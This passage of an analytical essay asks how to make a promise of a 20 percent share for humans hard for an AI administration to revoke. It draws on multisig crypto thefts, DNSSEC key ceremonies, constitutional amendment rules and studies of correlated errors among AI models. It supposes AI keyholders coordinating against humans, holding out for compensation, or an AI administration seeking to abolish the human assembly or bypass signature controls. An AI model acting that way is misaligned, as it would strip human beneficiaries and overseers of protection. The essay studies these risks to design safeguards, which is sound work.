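Attackers used a similar deception against Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, on 1 April 2026 and took about $285 million. BlockSec (2026) found that the attackers had induced two of the five signers on Drift's Security Council to approve harmful instructions in advance. Approvals on Drift's network normally expire quickly, but the attackers used a feature that kept these valid indefinitely. According to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, two signatures were enough because Drift had lowered its threshold from three to two days earlier, when it also replaced four of the five signers. The analytics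 firm TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also blamed the lack of a compulsory delay before changes took effect. Such a delay might have given someone time to notice.

Anyone who can change the threshold or the list of signers can weaken every promise that the multisignature rule protects. For the 20 percent promise, replacing a signer should therefore require at least as many consents as reducing the share.

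In September 2026, the signers of the Liquid Network followed their rule and still lost the money. Liquid issues tokens that are supposed to be backed one for one by bitcoin. Fifteen organisations guard the bitcoin, each with one key in specialised hardware, as DeFi Prime's *Liquid Network* describes, and any eleven can release it. If an attacker could obtain each key independently with probability 0.1, as in the table, the chance of obtaining at least eleven would be about one in 100 million.

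On 6 September attackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth around $320 million, without compromising any keys. Narula (2026) explains that a fault in the network's software let them create tokens that no bitcoin backed. The signers checked that each withdrawal destroyed the right number of tokens and went to an approved address. Both checks passed because the software treated the counterfeit tokens as real. Narula argues that even 100,000 signers would not have made the system meaningfully safer.

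Different software might have helped more than extra signers. Gizmodo (2026) reports that some computers on the network ran versions without the fault and rejected the false transaction, but the computers involved in withdrawals ran the faulty version. A limit on withdrawal size might also have helped. SideSwap, the service that passed the bitcoin on to the attackers, later admitted that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. The attackers, who called themselves well-meaning hackers, returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day.

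Funds can also become inaccessible even when every owner still has a key. In November 2017 a user took control of code shared by many of Parity's Ethereum multisig wallets and destroyed it. Parity, quoted by Sophos, counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, about $170 million at that week's price. The wallets could no longer act on their owners' signatures. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork, a change to the rules of the whole Ethereum network, could restore access. Ethereum's users never agreed on one, and the money stayed locked. Someone had pointed out the flaw that August, according to Proskauer, but Parity did not act on the warning.

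Multisig wallets that work rarely make the news, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such control fails. They are more useful for showing what a designer has to check besides the number of keys. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports figures from the security firm Blockaid, which attributes about $790 million of the $1.1 billion to the misuse of privileged keys, although nearly four in five attacks targeted code.

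### The internet's root key

The organisations that run the internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, also divide control of a key and take precautions against several of these failures. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, contracts PTI to operate this key, while Verisign operates the keys for everyday signing.

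IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to take part before anyone can use the root key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A second group of outsiders holds seven shares of the master key that protects the backups, and recovering that key takes five of them.

With the probabilities used above, a 3-of-7 rule would deadlock about 0.02 percent of the time, but an attacker would obtain enough credentials about 2.6 percent of the time. For a 5-of-7 rule, the two figures are reversed. The lower threshold suits routine signing, which has to continue. Each signature on the everyday keys is valid for at most 21 days, and officers usually meet four times a year to authorise another three months of signing, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. If the meetings stopped,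 the signatures would eventually expire.

The operators add other barriers to make up for the low threshold. The key stays in tamper-resistant hardware inside a guarded facility. BTW Media describes how different people control physical access, run the equipment, lead the ceremony and hold the credentials that activate the key. Three officers therefore could not use the key on their own. The policy publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, because the system doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

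Verisign prepares the list of keys to be signed a month or two ahead and sends it to IANA, the part of ICANN that signs it. Outside auditors and representatives of the internet community watch the signing ceremony (CircleID, 2023). This makes a deception like the one at Bybit harder. The recovery share holders must prove every year that they still have their shares, and a similar review might have caught the forgotten permission at Ronin. The signatures also expire, unlike the approvals at Drift.

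The officers do not control the rule itself, however. The policy lets a committee called the Policy Management Authority approve changes to it without the officers' consent. This has been tolerable partly because everyone involved wants the domain name system to keep working, but the administration in the 20 percent example would gain from changing the rule.

### Securing an act and compelling conduct

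A signature rule can secure an act that cannot happen without the signatures. One example is moving an asset out of escrow, where a third party holds it until agreed conditions are met. Another is loading a new AI model onto hardware that rejects any model without a valid signature. Keyholders can block either act by not signing.

Signatures cannot make anyone keep doing something. Paying people, protecting them and hearing their claims all take continuing effort, and whoever makes that effort can stop without a signature. The DNSSEC officers can prevent others from using the root key, but cryptography cannot make them attend the next ceremony. Liquid's signers kept all fifteen keys after the theft, but on 18 September users still could not withdraw their bitcoin, because only 3,400 remained to back about 4,000 tokens and signatures could not replace the missing 600.

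The 20 percent promise contains both kinds of obligation.

| Part of the promise | Can signatures secure it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the official figure at 20 percent | Yes | The machines that divide the flow must accept only a signed figure |
| Keeping a reserve for humans in escrow | Yes | The administration must have no other way to reach the reserve |
| Keeping the same AI model in charge of payments | Yes | The hardware must reject unsigned models |
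| Keeping the list of keyholders and the threshold | Yes | No administrator may be able to override the rule |
| Delivering 20 percent next year | No | The administration must go on producing and delivering it |
| Measuring the whole flow honestly | No | Someone must inspect the plants and count their output |
| Protecting humans from violence | No | Police or their equivalent must act when needed |
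| Hearing humans' claims in court | No | Judges must sit, and officials must carry out their rulings |

Even the first four rows depend on whether the administration, which operates the power plants and the lines, can send electricity around the machines that read the signed figure. If it can, the keyholders control little more than a number in a register.

With a deposit, the keyholders' signatures can secure part of the continuing duty. Suppose the administration owes humans 20 units a year from a flow of 100, and it puts 60 units in escrow, which the keyholders can pay out to humans if it delivers too little. If it delivers only 12 units a year, the deposit can cover the 8-unit shortfall for seven and a half years. This gives humans time to respond, and the administration gains nothing until the deposit runs out. After that, it keeps the 8 units a year unless someone can make it refill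 the deposit.

The deposit must also be worth something without the administration's help. Land, stored food or machines that humans can run would qualify. Credits for electricity that only the administration can generate would not, because their value would depend on the administration keeping another promise. The keyholders also need reliable information about what humans received. Without it, they could refuse to release the deposit while acting in good faith, as Liquid's signers were when they released funds.

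Keyholders would have more leverage if the administration regularly needed something from them. The hardware that runs its AIs could be designed to stop working unless enough keyholders renewed its authorisation every three months, and keyholders could refuse to renew it while humans went unpaid. But under a 3-of-5 rule, the three AI keyholders could renew it by themselves. A 5-of-5 rule would prevent that, but any one missing key would block renewal. If each key were independently unavailable with probability 0.1 at each renewal, at least one of the year's four renewals would fail in about 88 percent of years, compared with 3 percent under 3-of-5. Each failure could shut down the economy that humans also depend on. The administration would also have a strong reason to build hardware that needs no signatures.

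## Constitutional amendment thresholds and the cost of rigidity

Anyone who sets a signature rule must also decide how hard that rule should be to change. Constitution drafters face the same decision, and they usually choose entrenchment, which makes a provision harder to change than ordinary law. A higher barrier better protects beneficiaries against bad changes, but it also obstructs good ones.

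### How constitutions entrench their terms

Amending the US Constitution requires supermajorities under Article V. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. The states can also demand a convention to propose amendments, but Congress proposed all 27 that have been ratified. Article V also requires concurrence, meaning that Congress and the states must separately approve the same text.

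Any thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, however small they are. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Justice Antonin Scalia calculated that less than 2 percent of the population could prevent an amendment, and said, "It ought to be hard, but not that hard."

Greece relies more on delay and a second vote. Its single-chamber parliament must approve an amendment, and the parliament elected at the next general election must approve it again. One of the two votes requires a three-fifths majority and the other a simple majority. At least five years must also pass between revisions.

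*The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) argues that the intervening election, which is meant to give Greek voters a say, hardly does so because they choose a party for its general programme and pay little attention to the proposed amendment. The more serious obstacle to amendment is the need for a three-fifths majority among parties that distrust each other. A delay between votes makes an amendment harder to pass only if something can change in that time. If a proposal has a 30 percent chance of passing each vote and the votes are independent, it has a 9 percent chance of passing both. If the same people vote the same way twice, the chance remains 30 percent.

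Constitutions can also set different thresholds for different clauses. Slovenia requires a two-thirds majority to change its electoral system. In France an ordinary law is enough, and the country switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986. In Greece, a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two-thirds of parliament support it. Otherwise it takes effect at the election after that, so a governing party can still change the rules alone but can't be sure it will benefit.

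Some constitutional clauses cannot be amended. Greece's constitution forbids changes to the country's status as a parliamentary republic and to certain basic rights. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution barred amendments that would end the protection of the slave trade. Its only remaining limit on the content of amendments concerns the states' equal votes in the Senate.

The table applies these devices to the 20 percent promise.

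| Device | In the 20 percent example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Six of the assembly's nine members must approve a cut | A united assembly that wants the cut can reach any majority |
| Concurrence | The AIs, the court and the assembly must each approve | A body that wants the cut adds no protection |
| Delay and second vote | The keyholders must vote again two years later, after an assembly election | The same parties may hold the same views |
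| Tiered thresholds | A cut needs all five keyholders, but a new reporting format needs only three | Somebody must decide which tier a change belongs to |
| Unamendable clause | Nobody may lower the share below 10 percent | Nobody can correct a mistake in the clause |

Constitutional designers often trade off the number of bodies that must approve an amendment against the size of the majority required. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, found that 89 percent of countries that require only one body's approval also require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52 percent of countries that require three bodies to agree. Anyone who judged the difficulty of amendment by only one of these requirements would therefore misjudge many constitutions.

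### Changing the rule that sets the threshold

Congress and the states could use Article V to amend Article V. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that such self-amendment involves a contradiction. The new rule conflicts with the old rule that authorizes it, and the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contradict its premise. To resolve this, Ross assumed a more basic, unenacted rule that people must obey the present amending authority until it appoints a successor, and then obey the successor. The American philosopher Peter Suber replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems change their amendment clauses anyway. In his view, the result is law because people accept it as law, even if logicians cannot derive it.

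If some people can change the amendment rule more easily than the provision it protects, they will change the rule first. The provision is therefore only as hard to change as the easiest route to changing it, and each route is as hard as its hardest step.

Suppose the charter of the 20 percent promise requires all five keyholders to approve a cut, but lets any three amend that requirement. The three AIs can first lower the threshold from five to three and then cut the share, even if the assembly votes against both steps. The unanimity rule therefore protects the assembly no more than a 3-of-5 rule would.

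Suppose instead that changing the threshold takes four consents. The AIs then need the consent of the court, whose ideal share is 15 percent. The court would agree to a direct cut to 12 percent, but it might still refuse to lower the threshold to three. If the AI whose ideal is 5 percent controlled the proposals afterwards, it could get the other two AIs to agree to 5 percent, which the court likes less than 20. But if any keyholder could go on making proposals, majority voting would tend towards the middle ideal of 12 percent, which the court would accept. The humans' protection would therefore depend on how the court expects later bargaining to go.

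A safer charter would require all five consents to change the threshold, replace a keyholder, or move a clause into a lower tier. Suber invented a game, Nomic, that shows how this works. Players take turns changing the rules, but they cannot directly amend those labeled immutable. They must first vote unanimously to make such a rule an ordinary one. The two-step route is no easier, because its first step is as hard as the barrier it is meant to avoid.

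Many constitutions can be amended by more than one route. In Italy, an amendment can pass with two-thirds of both chambers, or with majorities in both and a referendum. Prime Minister Matteo Renzi had little hope of persuading two-thirds of the senators to reduce the Senate's powers, so he took his plan to a referendum, and voters rejected it. Tsebelis generalises from such cases that politicians choose whichever route is more likely to succeed. The choice depends on the proposal, so the designer of a promise has to check how easily the change its beneficiaries fear most could pass by each route.

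Unamendable clauses have the same weakness. If the charter forbids a share below 10 percent but doesn't protect that rule from amendment, the keyholders can delete the rule and then cut the share. Even if it does, a new charter could replace the whole document. Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no rule in the US Constitution is truly unamendable.

### Does formal difficulty matter?

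All of this assumes that a higher threshold makes change less likely. Political scientists have argued about that for thirty years.

In an influential early study from 1994, Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the fifty American states and 32 countries. He scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure by adding up its steps, then compared the scores with how often each constitution changed. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often. But Astrid Lorenz could not successfully apply his index to new countries.

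Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, studied 790 past and present constitutions and reached the opposite conclusion. No feature of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on the rate of amendment, and many estimates ran opposite to the expected direction. They also found that existing measures of amendment difficulty barely agreed with each other. They proposed that the rules matter less than amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the issue. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted amendment better than the rules did.

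In Britain, for example, Parliament can change any part of the constitution by a simple majority, yet politicians usually hold back. Contiades and Fotiadou also cite Britain, though they doubt that a single number can measure a country's constitutional culture.

A more basic problem with the measure is that democracies often keep the old amendment rule when they replace their constitutions, so a similar rate of amendment before and after may reflect the same rule rather than the same attitudes. Albert points out in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that Ginsburg and Melton's measure gives the United States the most rigid possible culture, because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, and one or two states refused changes that most wanted. The absence of amendments is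 therefore better evidence of a strict rule than of a culture hostile to amendment.

Tsebelis also objects that a country's past rate of amendment partly results from the same rules whose effect the researchers want to measure. Including that rate in the calculation can therefore make the rules' effect look smaller than it is.

Tsebelis built an index of constitutional rigidity for 94 democracies by adding up the majorities required in each elected body. Greece scores 0.6 for its three-fifths vote and 0.5 for its simple majority, or 1.10 in total. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers. Tsebelis counts two chambers as one if each party holds the same share of seats in both, and raises the score as those shares diverge, which gives Germany about 0.86. Minor requirements, such as a quorum, add 0.01 each.

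Constitutions that this index rates as more rigid are amended less often. The average democracy amends its constitution in about one year out of four, and Tsebelis estimates that adding a compulsory referendum would reduce this to about one in eight. He also predicted, and found, that amendment frequency would vary more among flexible constitutions. Strict rules keep amendments rare, but politicians may leave even an easily amended constitution alone if they are satisfied with it.

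Trivial amendments matter little to a beneficiary, so Tsebelis also asked experts to rate each amendment's importance. Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, repeats the test on 103 democracies. His estimates imply that a country of average rigidity makes a fundamental amendment about once in 26 years, and that adding a referendum would lower this to about once a century, though the second figure is very imprecise. Among the 72 countries that score eight or more on his democracy scale, the link between rigidity and the average rate of fundamental amendments is not statistically significant. There is better support for the finding that amendment rates vary less among rigid constitutions.

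The index also treats alternative amendment routes crudely. Tsebelis scores the route the constitution mentions first and subtracts 0.01 if there is another, no matter how easy that other route is. This may be tolerable when comparing a hundred countries, but it would be a poor way to assess a particular promise, because one easy alternative can make the main threshold irrelevant.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, list six studies that found strict rules reduce amendment and four that found no effect. Tarabar and Young, in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used surveys of national values to measure culture more directly in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended more often, and societies that disliked uncertainty amended less. Once they took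 these values into account, the amendment rate under the previous constitution no longer reliably predicted the current rate. Their results support the claim that culture matters but undermine Ginsburg and Melton's way of measuring it.

Mussel's *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* examines how the decision rule interacts with the party system. A two-thirds rule does little to restrain a party that has two-thirds of the seats, but it gives a veto to an opposition with slightly more than a third. Jackson's *The (Myth of Un)amendability of the US Constitution* (2015) argues that people exaggerate the difficulty of the US amendment procedure, and that amendments are rare partly because many Americans oppose them on principle.

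Formal rules probably limit how often a constitution can change, and within that limit the frequency depends on the aims of the people who operate the rules, as veto-player theory predicts. This evidence applies to an AI promise only with a large qualification, because Tsebelis deliberately excludes undemocratic countries, where rulers may ignore the constitution. His findings therefore describe what thresholds do where powerful people already obey the rules, and the humans in the example cannot assume that the administration will.

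How often a commitment is amended also doesn't show how well it is protected, since twenty amendments in a decade might all improve the 20 percent promise and a single one in a century could abolish it.

### What a high threshold costs

An amendment threshold protects bad terms as well as good ones. In 1669 the philosopher John Locke helped write a constitution for the American colony of Carolina that was supposed to last forever. The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Albert, recalls that it provided for a feudal society and was meant to prevent democracy from forming. The constitution did not last, and few people today would wish it had.

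Even a promise made for the right reasons can contain errors. Suppose the charter defines the flow as electricity, but twenty years later humans need computing power more. Delivering part of their share as computing power would leave all the parties together 10 units a year better off. Under a 5-of-5 rule, each keyholder can refuse unless it gets a share of the gain. If each demands 3 units, the demands total 15, which exceeds the gain, so the deal fails. If four ask for nothing and one AI holds out, that AI can demand nearly all of the 10. Economists call this a hold-out problem. The 5-of-5 rule lets the assembly stop a cut, but it also lets any AI demand compensation from humans for agreeing to a correction.

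The best-known example of such a rule is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had agreed. Many nobles valued this as protection for their liberties against the king. By the eighteenth century, sessions often ended without passing any laws, and only one session passed any during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III.

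Foreign governments took advantage by paying deputies to use their vetoes, since one deputy could stop a tax or an enlargement of the army. Russia, Prussia and Austria eventually divided Poland among themselves. The veto was only one cause, along with their armies and Poland's internal conflicts, but it made reform much harder when the country most needed it.

Under a unanimity rule, buying one party's refusal is thus cheaper than buying everyone's consent. This is less dangerous for the 20 percent promise than it was for Poland, because the humans keep their share if the parties cannot agree on a change. It becomes dangerous if the humans need something new, such as protection from a technology the charter's drafters did not foresee.

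The Polish Sejm could avoid the *liberum veto* by meeting as a confederation, a special association of nobles, which allowed it to decide by majority. Reformers used this procedure to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Russia invaded the next year, so the reform came too late to save the state.

### When people replace what they cannot amend

The American Articles of Confederation ended in a similar way. Amending them required the consent of all thirteen states. Congress tried to amend them so that it could tax imports, but Rhode Island blocked the first attempt and New York the second. In 1787 the Constitutional Convention bypassed the unanimity rule by drafting a replacement for the Articles, which would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so.

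In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis describes political change as a sequence in which people first try to change a policy, then to amend the constitution, and finally to replace it, taking each harder step only when the easier one fails. If a designer makes amendment almost impossible, some people who want change will consider replacement sooner.

Constitutions are less durable than their solemn language suggests. The average constitution has lasted 19 years, or 43 in a democracy, according to figures by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton that Albert cites in The Sun. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a constitution with an average life of 43 years would have about a one in ten chance of lasting 100 years. An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), treats ambitious executives as a principal threat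 and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. An AI administration that wanted a larger share would be an ambitious executive in this sense.

In their 2009 book, the same three researchers found that constitutions generally lasted longer if they were easier to amend, although extremely flexible ones had a higher risk of being replaced. This is evidence for moderate thresholds, but Tsebelis objects that they measured flexibility partly by how often countries amended their constitutions, and that they included dictatorships. Among democratic constitutions more than a hundred years old, he counts six flexible ones, including those of Norway and the Netherlands, and three rigid ones, those of the United States, Canada and Austria. His count is suggestive at most because, as he acknowledges, it leaves out constitutions that ended early.

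Replacement can also remove one veto player and leave the rest of the system in place. In a study of veto institutions such as upper houses of parliament, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish a restrictive one unless its party composition consistently resembled that of the lower house. Denmark and Sweden, for example, abolished their upper houses, while those of Germany and Australia have survived.

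This finding is uncomfortable for the 20 percent promise. Nobody has a reason to remove an absorbed keyholder, because it never blocks anything the others want. The assembly is the only keyholder that blocks the cut to 12 percent, so it is the one the administration would most like to abolish. That motive grows stronger as the assembly's veto becomes harder to get round lawfully.

### Can a credible promise also adapt?

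Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein's argument that policy can be both credible and adaptable depends on the same parties dealing with each other over many years. A party that exploits its veto may lose the others' cooperation later. If that loss is large enough, parties can refrain from opportunistic changes and still agree to necessary ones.

Suppose one AI could gain 6 units by refusing to approve a repair until the others pay. They would respond by ending a cooperative arrangement worth 1 unit a year to it, starting next year. If the AI values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the lost cooperation is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 units in total, so it approves the repair. If it values each year's income at only 80 percent of the previous year's, the loss is 4 units, so it refuses.

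Such cooperation needs parties that are patient, can recognise a hold-out, and can punish one another. The AI keyholders might satisfy these conditions among themselves, but humans who have lost their economic leverage could not punish a hold-out. The AIs might then easily adapt the promise to one another's needs and ignore those of the beneficiaries.

Better drafting can reduce the need for amendments. The charter could allow a lower share during a defined emergency and restore the full share automatically afterwards. It could also require all five keyholders to approve a cut to the share, but only the assembly and the administration to approve an improvement to its form. That would prevent the other AIs from demanding something in return for approving a repair. But defining an improvement carefully would become more important, since the administration might present a cut as one.

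### Rules that could last for millions of years

Until now, a badly chosen threshold has done limited damage because human institutions fail. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove this limit. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper covers institutions in general, and a constitution that AIs interpret and enforce would be one example.

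The argument begins with interpretation. A written text leaves new cases open, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. But the people who made the 20 percent promise could explain their intentions to an AI at length, including how to treat difficult cases. Later generations could store that AI and consult it about, for example, whether a new kind of power plant counts as part of the flow. Error correction and copies in many places could keep the stored mind intact almost indefinitely.

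The AIs enforcing the promise might also gradually change their values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experience and follow the majority, which would remove random errors. A very cautious institution could forbid lines of thought that might change its values, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy.

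Finally, the institution must survive its opponents. Past governments have often fallen because soldiers or officials stopped obeying them. If loyal AIs replaced these people, and most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up the institution, a rebellion would probably fail. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

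They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anybody is likely to do it. They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, but are less certain about giving AIs the intended values and preventing drift. Their case also depends on solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and nobody has solved it yet.

If Finnveden and colleagues are right, AI enforcement would solve much of the problem of revocable promises. They suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise between them. But AI enforcement would also prevent people from replacing a flawed charter, as Americans did in 1787. Suppose a badly set amendment threshold prevents a repair worth 2 units a year to humans. Humans lose 86 units if they replace the charter after 43 years, but 2 million if AIs enforce it for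 a million years.

A good promise also becomes more valuable the longer it lasts, so a long duration is not in itself a reason for a low threshold. The stronger argument for flexibility is that people will learn things that the charter's authors could not know. Little of this knowledge goes unused if a rule stays fixed for a few decades, but nearly all of it does over a million years. Interpreting the charter faithfully would not help if its original intention was mistaken.

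Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not become permanent at once. People could start with modest protection and strengthen it as they grew more confident about what they wanted. But waiting is risky for the humans in the example, because they can bargain best while AIs still need their work. If they leave the promise easy to revoke in those years, they may have no leverage left when they want to tighten it. They therefore have reason to make cuts very hard from the first day, even while they leave other terms open.

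Finnveden and colleagues consider a similar institution plausibly good, one that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The human assembly could be such a source, but AIs that faithfully carried out its decisions for a million years would do so even if somebody had packed or intimidated it.

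## When several keyholders count as one

A single event may produce all five consents that a charter requires for a cut, even if the charter protects that requirement as strictly as the share itself. From here on, we assume that every keyholder wants humans to keep 20 percent, which sets aside absorption and other problems that come from what keyholders want. Any consent to a cut is then wrongful, because the keyholder has made a mistake, believed something false or given in to pressure.

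Two keyholders are independent if learning that one has wrongly consented would not change the odds that the other will. Keyholders who deliberately coordinate are not independent, but keyholders can also fail together without communicating. This can happen through a common cause, which is a single fault, pressure or controller that makes several of them consent at once.

### Four kinds of independence

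Keyholders can be independent in one respect and not in others.

| Kind | Keyholders that have it | What could still make them all consent |
|---|---|---|
| Different controllers | Three companies each run their own AI | The AIs learned from similar data and make the same mistake |
| Different training and errors | Three AIs have unrelated designs and data | One company owns all three and orders them to sign |
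| Different information | Three keyholders each send their own inspectors to the power plants | The administration can cut off the electricity that all three run on |
| Different exposure to pressure | Three keyholders sit in different countries with their own power supplies | All three believe the same false report about the flow |

AIs from three developers in one country might have separate owners, training and inspectors, which covers the first three rows. Their government could still threaten to take away all three companies' licences.

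Separate ownership is the easiest kind of independence to check, which also makes it the easiest to overrate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

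In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AIs that supervise other AIs. A supervisor built like the models it watches can share their biases, so they recommend varied signals, more than one path of observation and separate authority for each supervisor. Their list roughly matches the first three rows but omits outside pressure, and the paper reports no experiments.

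### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose three AIs must all consent to a cut, and each wrongly consents with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly consent with probability 0.1³, or 0.001.

Now suppose half of each AI's risk comes from one common cause, such as a false report that all three would believe. With probability 0.05 the cause occurs and all three consent. If it does not occur, each AI has a separate chance of error of about 0.053, which keeps its total risk at 0.1. The probability that all three consent is then

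0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

about fifty times higher than before. Further keyholders of the same kind barely lower it.

| Keyholders that must all consent | Independent | Half of each one's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0526 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0501 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0500 |

Adding seven more AIs therefore barely lowers the figure, but adding one keyholder that the common cause cannot affect, with the same 0.1 risk of its own, lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005.

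A stricter threshold is no substitute for independent keyholders either. When thieves had to obtain each of five keys separately, moving from a 3-of-5 rule to 5-of-5 cut the risk of wrongful authorisation from 0.00856 to 0.00001. With the common cause, the same move cuts it only from about 0.051 to 0.050, and still makes deadlock more frequent.

The shared part of the risk can matter even when it is small. If only a tenth of each AI's risk comes from the common cause, all three consent with probability 0.011, eleven times what it would be if their risks were independent.

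Researchers often report dependence as a correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for parties that always err together. In the main example it is 0.47. If n parties have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent parties as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three AIs therefore count as about 1.5, and ten would count as about 1.9. Adding more could never raise the count above 1/ρ, or about 2.1. The formula is convenient for comparing studies, but it measures how much information an average of the parties' opinions contains, not the probability that they will all consent.

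### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method should be highly reliable if programs written separately also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with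 those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This actually happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. Programs written at different universities shared faults, so using two campuses did not prevent them. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest.

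The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. They had claimed that the gain from several versions might be smaller than the theory predicted, not that there was no gain. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to write.

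Some questions about the 20 percent promise may be like the angles. If a new kind of power plant makes it hard to say what the flow is, honest keyholders who never communicate may all accept the same plausible but wrong account.

### Models from separate developers

Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They compared the answers of 349 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. On the second set, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices.

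They then estimated what made a pair of models agree more. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points of agreement on the first set, but only 2.2 on the second. Sharing an underlying architecture, which they could check only on the first set, added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on the first set and 13.5 on the second. If someone picks the best model from each of several developers, the models' accuracy may therefore raise agreement by as much as separating the developers lowers it.

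In another test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate job applicants' résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so shared error explains only part of the gap. Still, like the applicants, the humans in the example need just one keyholder to decide differently from the rest.

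Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better in 400 cases with known answers. Each was wrong in about 8 percent of cases, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, nearly eight times the rate for independent judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison of six leading models, errors were about as correlated for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs from the same company (0.40).

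Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the last four added only 0.2 to that total. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine equally accurate independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human panels did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

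AI models also make correlated errors when forecasting, not just when answering multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas those among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is closer to a keyholder's task than multiple choice is, because anyone deciding whether to allow a cut has to predict its effects.

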